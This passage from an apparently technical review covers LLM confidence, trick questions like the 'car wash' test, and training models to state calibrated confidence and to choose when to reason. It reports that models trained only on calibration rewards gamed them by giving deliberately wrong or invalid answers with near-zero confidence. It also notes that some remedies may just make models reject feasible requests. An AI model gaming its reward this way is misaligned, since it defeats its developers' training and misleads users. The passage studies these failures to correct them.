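Mode selection depends on how early a useful prediction can be made, and the evidence on this is mixed. Kumaran and colleagues found almost no trace of the model's later confidence at the last token of the question, before it had read the four options. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found useful predictions at the last token of open-ended questions. The difference in format may explain the different results, because confidence in a multiple-choice answer depends partly on how tempting the wrong options are, which the model can't assess before reading them. With an open-ended question, the model has everything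 it needs by the last token. The two groups also predicted different things, since Kumaran and colleagues predicted the model's confidence and Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues predicted its success.

Models seem able to use an internal estimate of their chances of being right to decide whether to answer, but this doesn't establish that they use it to decide whether to think first. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that some models replied "I don't know" without being told they could, mostly on questions with low probe scores. Kumaran and colleagues tested models without extended reasoning on single-token answers, and they leave open whether confidence plays the same role when a model reasons.

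Evidence on reasoning length suggests that language models mostly do not use their confidence to decide how long to think. In *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It* (2026), accuracy generally rose with stated confidence, but no model consistently reasoned for longer when its confidence was low. On questions they were confident about, Anthropic's models often wrote less, while several open-weight models wrote more.

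Models may instead respond to how hard a question looks. Lugoloobi and colleagues used competition problems with known difficulty for secondary school students. Their probes predicted this human difficulty from activations better than they predicted the model's own success rate, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 compared with 0.40 to 0.64. GPT-OSS-20B wrote more on problems that students find hard, even when it could solve them reliably. That would fit a model that has learned from human text which questions people struggle with. However, the model was also less often right on the problems it wrote more about, so the results don't fully separate human difficulty from difficulty for the model.

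For direct answers, the information is at least partly present, and models don't make full use of it. Much less is known about the gain from thinking. The probes described here predict success in one mode, or agreement among attempts, and none was trained on the difference in success between the two modes on the same question. Measuring that difference takes many attempts in each mode, because single attempts are too noisy. If a model has about an even chance of being right in both modes, the measured gain on that question would typically be off by 22 percentage points with ten attempts in each mode, and by 10 points with fifty.

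## Questions that look easier than they are

Some questions look so much like common ones that a model confidently gives the usual answer, even though one detail makes it wrong. A system that has the model think longer only when its confidence is low will miss these errors.

The best-known example appeared on the social network Mastodon in February 2026. A user who wanted to wash a car asked, "The car wash is 50 meters away. Should I walk or drive?" The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all recommended walking, as Jo (2026) recounts in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*.

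### Fifty-three models and ten thousand people

Four days after the post, Wunderlich, in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, published results for the company Opper. Each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning. On a single run, 11 of the 53 chose "drive". Opper then ran every model ten more times:

| Right answers out of ten | Models |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5 |
| 7 or 8 | 3 |
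| 1 to 6 | 12 |
| 0 | 33 |

Claude Opus 4.6, Grok-4 and three Gemini models were right every time. They probably had not learned the answer from the online discussion, which was only days old.

If we measured confidence by agreement among these ten answers, 33 models would have 100% confidence in a wrong answer. Low agreement would be a more useful warning for the 15 models whose answers varied. A right answer could also come from bad reasoning. Perplexity's Sonar chose "drive" on the single run because producing food for the walker would supposedly pollute more than the car. It then made the same argument in all ten repeat runs but chose "walk" each time.

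Opper also had the polling company Rapidata ask 10,000 people the question, and 71.5% chose "drive". Only seven models did better. Careless tapping is unlikely to explain all the human errors, because 57% of participants would have had to choose at random. Some people may have thought the question was whether such a short drive is worth the trouble.

Opper had a commercial interest in the result. The post recommends adding context to prompts as a remedy, and Opper sells tools for doing that, as well as access to models. Academic researchers have since found the same failure.

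### How high the confidence is

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, measured seven open models' preference for "walk" without letting them write any reasoning. Their score is

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

If "walk" and "drive" are the only options, a score of s implies a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) for "walk". For a car wash 100 metres away, the table gives the average score over six phrasings and the probability it implies.

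| Model | Score | Probability of "walk" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +13.8 | over 99.999% |
| Qwen3-14B | +12.0 | over 99.999% |
| Qwen3-32B | +5.9 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | +4.7 | 99.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +2.3 | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +2.2 | 90% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | −2.4 | 8% |

With these averages, a gate with a 95% threshold would make only GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.5-27B reconsider a wrong answer. The other four models that favour "walk" would give that answer immediately. Catching Qwen3-4B's error would require a threshold so high that the model would think about nearly every question.

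The researchers then varied the distance from 10 metres to 100 kilometres and compared the car wash with a trip to a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is close. Every model's preference for walking faded with distance in much the same way for both trips. Qwen3-32B switched to driving at 5 kilometres for coffee and at 2 kilometres for the car wash. The need for the car should make the model choose driving at every distance, but it only lowers the preference for walking by a roughly constant amount, which isn't enough at short distances. GPT-OSS-120B gets the car wash question right mainly because it has little preference for walking, even to a coffee shop 10 metres away.

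At 10 metres, Qwen3.5-27B's probability of "walk" is 99.8% for coffee and 92% for the car wash. The lower probability is still a faint warning, but a gate processes one question at a time, and 92% looks low only when compared with the coffee question.

### Was there no thinking?

One explanation is that the models answered without thinking first. In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge doesn’t mean what you think*, the scientist Chris Hay attributes the failures mostly to small models and to models with thinking switched off. The blogger chorrocks found some support for this in May 2026, in *The Carwash Test, Part II*. Every GPT model tested failed with thinking off, and all but GPT-5.4 passed with it on. Each result came from a single run in a consumer app, so chance may have affected some of them.

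Other models reasoned at length and still recommended walking. In *Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, 2026), Qwen3-8B answered the question under five prompts, 20 times per prompt with thinking on and 20 times with it off. It recommended walking in 89% of the runs with thinking and 95% of those without. Thinking appeared to help more in an earlier analysis, but a 1,024-token limit had cut off many replies before they reached an answer.

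In a run that chorrocks recorded in April, DeepSeek R1 correctly concluded while thinking that the user should drive, but then treated the question as a riddle and answered "walk". The model passed a retest in May.

Thinking also helped only a little on *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026), a wider set of trick questions. It raised accuracy by about 3 points for both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and lowered it on some types of question. Across eight models, accuracy averaged 40% on the type that resembles the car wash question, though that type has only five questions.

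What the model writes while thinking seems to matter more than whether it thinks. The earlier of Jo's two studies gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 different instructions for answering. One, STAR, has the model write out the situation, task, action and result in that order.

| Prompt | Right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Question alone | 0 |
| Role as an expert adviser | 0 |
| Role and user details, including that the car is in the driveway | 6 |
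| Role and STAR | 17 |
| Role, STAR and user details | 19 |

With the role and STAR, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash in all 17 successes and as getting the person there in the three failures.

This remedy is fragile. With STAR, Qwen3-8B recommended walking every time. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all 100 runs with STAR alone, but in at most 6 of 20 runs when the same instructions were part of a longer prompt written for a commercial product.

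### A stock comparison, or a car that is already there?

The model may also fail partly because it assumes the car is already at the car wash. In Opper's test, Claude Opus 4.5 suggested walking there and then driving the car through the wash, which fits this explanation. One user also reported that GPT-5.2 switched to "drive" when told that the car was at home. If this were the whole explanation, though, saying where the car is should nearly always fix the answer. It did so in only 6 of 20 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and Qwen3-8B still recommended walking in at least 85% of runs.

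The best-supported explanation is that the wording prompts a stock comparison between walking and driving, in which a short distance favours walking. The distance experiment supports this, as does a broader test by Li and colleagues, in which average accuracy rose from 70% to 84% as the misleading cue weakened.

Another user found that GPT-5.2 with thinking answered "walk" to the plain question and "drive" when the prompt introduced it as a brainteaser. This is only one pair of replies, and the model's answers may vary, but the label could plausibly make the model consider more than the usual comparison. Treating the question as a riddle doesn't always help, since it had the opposite effect when DeepSeek R1 did so.

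Early evidence also suggests that thinking has to overcome an existing leaning toward one answer. Jo used a second model, trained to answer questions about activations, to interpret those of Qwen3-8B just before it gave its recommendation. The reading was "walk" in 15 of 22 runs, compared with 4 of 23 readings on unrelated text. It was also "walk" in five of the six runs that ended in "drive". The samples are small, and the method worked only when the question to the second model named both options.

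Even when a model notices that a request can't work, its answer may not change. *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 1,145 impossible requests, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, with numbers added to encourage a calculation.

| Model | Rejected the request | Noticed the problem but complied | Never raised the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.8% | 13.5% | 31.1% |
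| GPT-5.5 | 45.5% | 21.7% | 32.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.1% | 44.0% | 28.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8% | 16.1% | 59.7% |

GLM-5.1 noticed the problem about as often as Claude Opus 4.7 but usually complied anyway. Wu and colleagues took cases of this kind from four models and asked about the underlying fact by itself. More than 90% of the replies were correct, so the models mostly had the knowledge they needed. The failure rates are a poor guide to everyday use, because the researchers kept rewriting the requests and selected versions that a strong model failed.

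### First answers that feel right to people

Psychologists have studied similar errors in people. Shane Frederick's Cognitive Reflection Test, published in 2005, has three questions, each with an obvious but wrong answer. The best known asks how much a ball costs if a bat and the ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but the bat would then cost $1.10 and the total would be $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. Of more than 3,400 people, 17% got all three right and 33% got none right. Those who answered 10 cents also thought the problem was easier, estimating that 92% of people would solve it, while those who had solved it estimated 62%.

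In experiments published in 2011, Valerie Thompson and colleagues studied what makes people reconsider an answer. Participants gave the first answer that came to mind, rated how right it felt, and then took as long as they liked to give a final answer. When this "feeling of rightness" was weak, people thought for longer and changed their answer more often. The feeling tended to be stronger when the first answer had come quickly.

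A confidence gate works in much the same way, but it uses the probability of the first answer instead of the feeling, so it fails in the same way. People also show a faint warning like the one in Qwen3.5-27B's probabilities. In 2013, Wim De Neys and colleagues found that people who answered 10 cents were less confident than they were on a version of the problem without the trap.

A model's confidence differs from a person's feeling of rightness in both its source and its effect. People can sense how quickly an answer came to them, but a transformer produces an easy token no faster than a hard one. Its high probabilities mostly reflect what followed similar text in training. People also think more when their feeling of rightness is weak, whereas models don't consistently reason for longer when their confidence is low.

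People and models also fall for different questions. Most people know from experience that they need to bring their car to a car wash, and current models have probably seen the bat-and-ball problem many times in training. Tests of reflection designed for people are therefore a poor source of trick questions for models.

### Building a test set

A test made up only of trick questions can't distinguish good judgement from a habit of caution. When asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash, a model might answer "drive" because the car has to be washed, or because it recommends driving in every such case. Asking about a trip to the car wash to buy a gift card separates these explanations, because walking is then the better choice. Frederick used a similar comparison. When a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents together and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel, people do much better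 than on the bat-and-ball problem, although the algebra is the same.

Li and colleagues built 100 such pairs, called CORE-100. In one, changing "couch" to "lamp" removes the reason not to carry the item on foot. The two versions differ in length by at most two words, and at least four of five human raters had to agree on the better action in each. The researchers fixed the questions before running any model on them and varied the order of the options. Their score is

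S = P(cautious choice | requirement present) − P(cautious choice | requirement absent)

where the cautious choice is the one that meets the hidden requirement, such as driving. A model that always makes the cautious choice scores 0, and a perfect model scores 1.

| | Cautious, requirement present | Cautious, requirement absent | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
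| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.61 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

Claude Opus 4.6 ranks first of the ten models on the trick versions alone, but fourth on S. The human score is somewhat too high because the same ratings were used to choose which pairs to keep.

Pairs also show when a remedy only makes a model more cautious. Telling GPT-5.4 to list the necessary conditions first hardly changed its answers when the requirement was present, but made it 5 points more likely to apply a requirement that was absent. Wu and colleagues report large gains from telling models to check whether a request is feasible. Their main test has no feasible versions of the requests, so some of the gain could come from models rejecting more requests whether or not they are feasible.

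The questions also need fresh wording. Marina Danilevsky, another scientist quoted by IBM, says that models have learned the viral examples. Yet in July 2026, the ten models in CORE-100 chose to drive only 46% of the time when asked about walking across the street to have new tyres fitted to a car. Changing the distance in the original question is unlikely to be enough, because a model could still recognise it. New situations are safer, and the developers should keep them private until testing ends.

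To test mode selection, a developer has to record separately whether the model thought and whether it answered correctly. The developer should run each question several times with thinking off, several times with it on, and several times with the model free to choose. The first two sets of runs show how much thinking helps the model, and the third shows whether it chooses to think when thinking helps. On the car wash question, Qwen3-8B could choose to think every time and still be wrong in most runs, so its choice of mode would have little to do with the errors. But a GPT model that fails only with thinking off would need to choose thinking more often on this question.

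The same subtraction measures how well a model chooses when to think. The score is how often it thinks when thinking helps, minus how often it thinks when thinking doesn't help. A model that thinks on 80% of the trick versions and 75% of the plain ones scores only 0.05, even if nearly all its answers are right.

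## Training a model to state its chance of being right

To decide well whether to think before answering, a model needs to estimate its chance of being right with and without thinking. Rewarding only correct answers doesn't teach it to state such an estimate, so several research groups have added a reward that depends on the stated number. This works well on questions like those in training and less well on others. Also, in most published results the model gives the number after thinking, when it is too late to decide whether to think.

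### Why honesty earns the most

Suppose an answer has a true chance q of being right and the model states a confidence s. The reward is the Brier score with its sign reversed, or minus the squared gap between s and the outcome. The expected reward and its slope are

E = −q(1 − s)² − (1 − q)s²

dE/ds = 2q(1 − s) − 2(1 − q)s = 2(q − s)

The expected reward rises with s until s reaches q and then falls, so it peaks at s = q. If an answer is 60% likely to be right, stating 60% gives an average reward of −0.24, stating 90% gives −0.33 and stating 100% gives −0.40. Training doesn't require a value for q, because scoring each answer only on whether it was right still makes q the stated chance with the highest average reward over many answers.

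The gap between s and the outcome must be squared, because penalizing the plain distance would teach the model to exaggerate. Under that penalty, a model that is right 60% of the time would receive an average reward of −0.48 for stating 60% and −0.40 for stating 100%.

### Why correct answers still need a reward

A model that always states its true chance q of being right gets an average reward of −q(1 − q). That is −0.24 for an answer that is 60% likely to be right, −0.09 for one that is 90% likely, and 0, the best possible reward, for one that is certain to be wrong. With only this reward, a model can therefore get the best possible result by giving a useless answer and stating 0% confidence.

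Models do learn to earn a squared-error reward by giving wrong answers and stating near-zero confidence in them. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a model already trained to answer correctly and continued training it with that reward alone. Its accuracy fell to 0%, while its ECE and Brier score were perfect. In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) saw similar behavior when they trained a model for correctness first and confidence afterwards. Given a simple problem about parallel vectors, the model stated a confidence of 0.003 and asked for more context.

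Adding 1 point for a right answer removes the incentive. The expected reward for an honest model becomes

q − q(1 − q) = q²

which rises with q. A deliberately wrong answer now earns 0, a 30% guess earns 0.09 and a 90% answer earns 0.81. The best policy is to give the answer most likely to be right and state its true chance.

Log loss also rewards honesty, but when it is combined with a 1-point reward for correctness, a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score higher than an honest attempt whenever the chance of being right was below about 65%. For example, an honest 30% guess would score −0.31 on average, while the deliberately wrong answer would score 0. Damani and colleagues tested this with a guessing game in which a model saw up to five random draws and had to predict the next from five possibilities. With log loss, the model gave an invalid answer and 0% confidence nearly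 every time, and its accuracy was 0%. With squared error, its accuracy was 34.4%. Log loss doesn't always lead to deliberately wrong answers, and on ordinary questions the log-loss model was only 2.6 points less accurate.

### RLCR

Damani and colleagues call the combined reward RLCR, short for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. The model thinks, answers, analyzes what might be wrong with its answer, and states a confidence between 0 and 1. They trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of those paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to answer without enough information.

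The table compares RLCR with training with a correctness-only reward, and with a second 7-billion-parameter model trained to judge the correctness-only model's answers. The last three columns are averages over six other question sets.

| | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Other sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
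| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with a separate judge | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The correctness-only model gave nearly 100% confidence for almost every answer, so its ECE on HotpotQA equals its error rate. When the correctness-only and RLCR models were asked who won an oceanography award in 2018, each gave a wrong name, the first with 100% confidence and the second with 25%.

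Most of the improvement comes from the reward, not the written analysis. The RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09 when the researchers told it to skip the analysis, and the correctness-only model's ECE fell only to 0.34 when they had it write one. The improvement also depends on the starting model. ECE fell from 0.38 to 0.09 with OLMo-2-7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 with Qwen3-8B.

The average for the other sets doesn't show that the errors ran in both directions. On SimpleQA, the RLCR model was right 12% of the time and had an ECE of 0.34. On CommonsenseQA, it was right 91% of the time and had an ECE of 0.30. The correctness-only model had a lower ECE there, 0.09, because it was always nearly certain and the test was easy. If the errors on each set ran mostly in one direction, the RLCR model's average confidence was about 46% on SimpleQA and 61% on CommonsenseQA. Its confidence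 would then have risen by only 15 points while its accuracy rose by 79, which would be another case of the hard-easy effect, even though the model was trained to be calibrated.

Researchers disagree about whether RLCR lowers accuracy. Damani and colleagues found a drop of less than a point on the training task. Ma and colleagues found a larger drop on competition maths and offered a proof that improving calibration conflicts with improving accuracy. If a model is overconfident and its more confident replies are more often right, a training step that improves calibration also tends to lower accuracy, because one way to reduce average confidence is to give those replies less often. This is compatible with the q² result, which describes the best final policy and not the steps that lead to it. Ma and colleagues' method avoids the conflict by keeping the rewards for accuracy and calibration separate.

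### CALIBER: one estimate before thinking and one after

RLCR trains only post-thinking confidence. *RL-ARC*, from October 2026, also uses the confidence a model expresses in its reasoning. Finlay and colleagues, at Cohere Labs, designed CALIBER to train one estimate before thinking and one after. The model writes four things in order:

1. its pre-thinking confidence
2. its reasoning
3. its answer
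4. its post-thinking confidence

Each number has its own target. During training the model attempts every problem many times, and the target for pre-thinking confidence is the share of those attempts that are right. The target for post-thinking confidence is 1 if this particular attempt is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward for attempt i is

Rᵢ = cᵢ + fᵢ + [1 − (preᵢ − p̂)²] + [1 − (postᵢ − cᵢ)²]

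where cᵢ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, fᵢ is 1 if the reply follows the format, and p̂ is the success rate over all attempts at the problem.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets three right, so p̂ = 3/8 = 0.375. (The real training used 32 attempts.) Here are four of the eight attempts, with invented confidences. Each follows the format, which adds 1 point to its total.

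| Answer | Pre-thinking confidence | Post-thinking confidence | Points for correctness | Points for pre-thinking | Points for post-thinking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.80 | 0.90 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 3.81 |
| Right | 0.40 | 0.30 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 3.51 |
| Wrong | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.82 | 0.19 | 2.01 |
| Wrong | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 2.96 |

The best pre-thinking confidence is 0.375 on all eight attempts. The best post-thinking confidence would be 1 on the three right attempts and 0 on the five wrong ones, if the model could tell them apart.

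Using the success rate rather than each attempt's outcome as the target for pre-thinking confidence mainly reduces noise. Both targets favour the same 0.375 on average, because the model states its confidence before the attempts diverge. But a single outcome is always 0 or 1, while the average of 32 attempts is typically within 9 percentage points of the true chance. For post-thinking confidence, the choice of target changes what the model learns. Using the success rate would reward a confidence of 0.375 even on an attempt that ended in an obvious contradiction.

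### Keeping the early estimate from collapsing

When Finlay and colleagues trained with all the rewards from the start, the pre-thinking estimates settled on a few values and never recovered. This happened because GRPO compares each attempt's total reward only with the average for the same problem. If all eight attempts begin with 80%, each earns 0.82 points for that estimate. The estimate is far too high, but training doesn't lower it because every attempt earns the same reward for it. An attempt that says 75% instead gains only 0.04 points, while a right answer earns a whole point.

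They therefore added a warm-up stage that rewarded only pre-thinking confidence and the format. It lasted 400 of the 500 training steps for a 7-billion-parameter model and 100 steps for a 30-billion-parameter one. By the end of the warm-up, the estimates covered a wide range, and the remaining steps used all four rewards. Because the warm-up ignored correctness, it risked the problem that Li and colleagues had, but the finished models answered about as accurately as the others.

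### Results on maths

Finlay and colleagues trained both models on 30,000 maths problems with numerical answers. They compared CALIBER with RLCR and with simplified versions of three other methods, including those of Ma and colleagues and Li and colleagues. All the methods shared the same data and training algorithm, and differed in when the model states its confidence and what target that confidence has to match. These are the results on 1,000 new problems of the same kind:

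| Confidence and its target | 7B: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy | 30B: ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward only | 0.211 | 0.502 | 78.9% | 0.162 | 0.528 | 83.3% |
| After thinking, this attempt (RLCR) | 0.092 | 0.753 | 78.6% | 0.029 | 0.807 | 82.6% |
| After thinking, success rate | 0.079 | 0.793 | 79.3% | 0.039 | 0.787 | 82.7% |
| After thinking, average of the two | 0.059 | 0.780 | 78.9% | 0.027 | 0.811 | 81.7% |
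| Before thinking, success rate | 0.070 | 0.681 | 80.1% | 0.023 | 0.508 | 82.8% |
| Both (CALIBER) | 0.028 | 0.806 | 78.0% | 0.022 | 0.797 | 81.7% |

On the 7B model, ECE falls from 0.211 with the correctness-only reward to 0.028 with CALIBER, less than half that of the next best method. Accuracy is 0.9 points lower. On the 30B model, four methods perform similarly. Their ECE is between 0.022 and 0.029, and two of them are slightly better than CALIBER at separating right answers from wrong ones. The maths scores make every method look somewhat better than it is, because the researchers used the same 1,000 problems to pick the best checkpoint from each training run.

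Matching post-thinking confidence to the success rate works better than the argument about targets would suggest. On the 7B model it gives a higher AUROC than RLCR. This is probably because wrong answers are more common on hard problems, so an estimate of a problem's difficulty can separate many right answers from wrong ones without judging the particular attempt.

CALIBER's models can judge their own attempts to some extent. One problem describes a flu outbreak that reaches 196 people after two rounds and asks how many people each person infects per round. The 7B model was 80% confident before it started. It set up the wrong equation, got about 13.5 when the answer had to be a whole number, and answered 14. Its confidence fell to 30% only after it had done this work.

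### Transfer, and the swapped targets

Finlay and colleagues then tested the maths-trained models on graduate-level science (GPQA), trivia (TriviaQA) and obscure facts (SimpleQA). They also trained versions with the targets swapped, so that pre-thinking confidence had to match whether the individual attempt was correct, and post-thinking confidence had to match the success rate. The table gives the ECE of post-thinking confidence.

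| | 7B: correctness only | CALIBER | Swapped | 30B: correctness only | CALIBER | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.211 | 0.028 | 0.024 | 0.162 | 0.022 | 0.087 |
| GPQA | 0.609 | 0.093 | 0.123 | 0.400 | 0.025 | 0.143 |
| TriviaQA | 0.317 | 0.082 | 0.128 | 0.418 | 0.111 | 0.256 |
| SimpleQA | 0.789 | 0.296 | 0.529 | 0.942 | 0.399 | 0.536 |

Calibration learned from maths carries over well to science and fairly well to trivia. Calibration error stays high on SimpleQA, where the models answer about 5% of questions correctly and the 30B model's average confidence after thinking is about 45%. That is much better than near-certainty, but it would still badly mislead a user who took it literally.

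The swapped version is worse on all three unfamiliar sets at both sizes, though slightly better on maths at 7B. This supports matching each number to its own target, but the 30B models, which show the largest differences, may differ in more than their targets. The swapped training reportedly had a first stage of 400 steps. If that applied at 30B as well as 7B, it was longer than the 30B CALIBER model's warm-up, which took 100 steps.

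RLCR's reward is the same as CALIBER's but without the pre-thinking part. On the 7B model, adding that part lowered ECE from 0.149 to 0.093 on GPQA and from 0.546 to 0.296 on SimpleQA. Finlay and colleagues suggest that an early estimate makes the model assess whether it can solve a problem at all, so it can use the later estimate to judge the solution. This explanation is harder to support at 30B, because the early estimate contains almost no information.

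### How good is the estimate made before thinking?

All of CALIBER's published ECE and AUROC scores evaluate post-thinking confidence, so they say little about the estimate that could help a model decide whether to think. The paper's appendix does give average confidence at both points. For the 30B model:

| | Accuracy | Before thinking: right answers | Wrong answers | After thinking: right answers | Wrong answers |
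|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 81.7% | 93.6% | 91.2% | 86.8% | 64.6% |
| GPQA | 58.0% | 89.0% | 88.8% | 64.8% | 50.4% |
| TriviaQA | 57.0% | 89.9% | 88.5% | 79.7% | 52.5% |
| SimpleQA | 4.9% | 87.8% | 87.6% | 53.4% | 44.3% |

Before thinking, the model states about a 90% chance of success on every set, including the one where it nearly always fails. The warm-up may have produced varied estimates that later training made uniform again. The 7B model does better. On maths, its average confidence before thinking is 78.5% for answers that turn out right and 62.6% for those that turn out wrong. On SimpleQA, the average drops to about 37%, which is still far too high.

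The 30B baseline that states its confidence only before thinking shows that a good ECE can be misleading. Its ECE on maths is 0.023, almost as good as CALIBER's, but its AUROC of 0.508 is close to chance. The model seems to state about 80% confidence whatever the question, much like the imaginary Model B. On maths, 80% is within 3 points of its accuracy. On the other sets, its ECE is 0.190, 0.183 and 0.756, and adding each of these to its accuracy on that set gives about 80%.

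That baseline is a simplified version of the method of Li and colleagues, and the original does much better. They also have the model state its confidence first and reward it for matching the success rate. But they apply that reward only to the tokens of the confidence statement, and the correctness reward only to the rest of the reply. They compare and rescale each reward separately within the group, so differences in correctness no longer obscure small differences in stated confidence. CALIBER's warm-up was meant to solve the same problem.

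Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters were trained on maths to state their confidence before answering. The stated number had an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.88 on new maths problems and 0.67 to 0.73 on programming and factual questions, although some of the maths tests were small enough for chance to affect the results. A probe on the 7B model's activations did better than the stated number on maths (0.84 against 0.71), but worse on programming (0.62 against 0.72) and facts (0.64 against 0.69). In a separate comparison on maths, stating confidence first took about 10 tokens, while RLCR needed about 840 before it gave a number. RLCR's number was better at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.85 against 0.73, but it comes too late to help decide whether to think.

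Even an excellent pre-thinking estimate is not enough to estimate the gain from thinking, which also requires direct-answer confidence. The same kind of reward could train direct-answer confidence, using repeated attempts without reasoning to set the target, but neither CALIBER nor Li and colleagues' method has the model state both numbers.

### What models learn when they learn to predict themselves

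In *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition* (September 2026), Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer examined what a model's trained confidence estimate is based on. They had ten small open models answer multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic without reasoning. They then trained each model, through a LoRA adapter and a probe, to predict before answering how much probability it would give to the correct option. They tested the models on whole topics kept out of training.

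Before this training, the models' stated confidence was almost unrelated to their accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04. After training, the predictions read from a probe had a correlation of 0.73 with accuracy. Some of the gain may come from reading a probe instead of asking for a number, but an untrained probe would give arbitrary values, so there was no exact baseline.

The researchers also compared the predictions with output consistency, which measures how concentrated a model's answers are:

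consistency = 1 − H / log M

M is the number of options and H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over them. Consistency is 1 when all the probability is on one option, even if that option is wrong, and 0 when it is spread evenly.

On medical topics left out of training, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions of its own accuracy had a correlation of 0.94 with the consistency of its answers and 0.81 with its actual accuracy. The correlation with accuracy was lower because, on many questions where the model reliably chose the same wrong option, it predicted that it would probably be right. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of blind guessing, although its accuracy on many questions was close to zero.

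On arithmetic the pattern reversed, and the predictions correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. Yax and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training and test questions. The test questions were multiplications by a one-digit number, and the training questions included harder multiplications as well as easy additions and subtractions. When they tested the arithmetic-trained models on science and medicine, the predictions followed consistency again. Across the test questions, predictions tended to follow accuracy when similar questions had appeared in training and consistency when they had not.

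The researchers describe these as two forms of self-knowledge. A model tracks consistency by using something about its own state, which it can do for any question. It tracks accuracy by learning its record on a topic, much as an outside observer would. Models learned to track consistency early in training and accuracy later. The ability to track consistency also remained when the researchers moved the probe to the middle of the network, so it doesn't come just from reading answer probabilities that are already nearly complete.

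Similarity may not be the whole explanation. The digits and operation in an arithmetic problem show how hard it is, so a record of past problems may be unusually easy to apply to new ones. Medical facts may have no comparable signs of difficulty. The models were also small, compressed to save memory, and limited to multiple-choice questions.

If the result holds more widely, it limits what training can do for questions that look easier than they are. A model that chooses "walk" with near-certainty is very consistent, so its trained confidence would probably be high too, unless the training included similar traps. Training looks more promising for sums, which are among the questions where thinking helps most. A model trained to predict its own results on sums can apparently predict quite precisely which ones it will get wrong if it answers without working them out.

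## Training a model to choose between answering at once and thinking

If a model only estimates its chance of being right, someone still has to decide from that estimate whether it should think. Developers can instead train the model to make that decision. The model attempts each training question both with and without thinking, a program marks the answers, and reinforcement learning makes the better mode more likely on similar questions. Developers usually add a small bonus to the reward for answering without thinking, so that the model thinks only where thinking raises accuracy by more than the bonus.

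In most of this work, a model skips thinking by leaving the thinking part of its reply empty. It can still write out its working in the answer, and it does so on maths problems. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 averaged 658 tokens per competition problem without thinking and 4,887 with it. "Short mode" is therefore a more accurate name for this than "direct answer".

### One easy and one hard question

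The method of Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptThink*, gives each reply the score

score = δ × s + c − r

Here s is 1 if the reply skips thinking and 0 otherwise, and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 otherwise. The term r is the fraction of 16 attempts at this question that the original model got right while thinking, measured before training. The bonus δ is 0.05. Training makes replies with positive scores more likely and replies with negative scores less likely.

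Suppose the model gets an easy question right 95% of the time in short mode and 97% after thinking. Short replies score 0.05 + 0.95 − 0.97 = +0.03 on average, and thinking replies score 0.97 − 0.97 = 0, so training favours short mode. On a hard question, the model is right 30% of the time in short mode and 95% after thinking. Short replies now score 0.05 + 0.30 − 0.95 = −0.60 on average, and thinking replies still score 0, so training favours thinking.

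The score favours thinking exactly when thinking raises the chance of success by more than δ, the gain needed to make thinking worthwhile. The model never has to estimate its chance of success with or without thinking.

But the model sees each training question only once, with about eight attempts in each mode. Even on the easy question, chance would typically move the measured gain by about 10 points, twice the size of the bonus. The model can learn the gain only by pooling many similar questions, so what it learns depends on which questions it treats as similar.

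### Other rewards favour other choices

Small changes to the reward can reverse the model's choice. *Thinkless* (Fang, Ma and Wang, 2025) uses a reward of 1 for a right short answer, 1 − γ for a right answer after thinking, and −1 for any wrong answer. AutoThink, the method in *Learning When to Think* (Tu, Lin and colleagues, 2025), starts with a reward of 2 for a right short answer, −1 for a wrong short answer, 1 for a right answer after thinking, and 0 for a wrong answer after thinking.

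The table gives the average reward for skipping and for thinking on four invented questions, with γ set to 0.1 for illustration.

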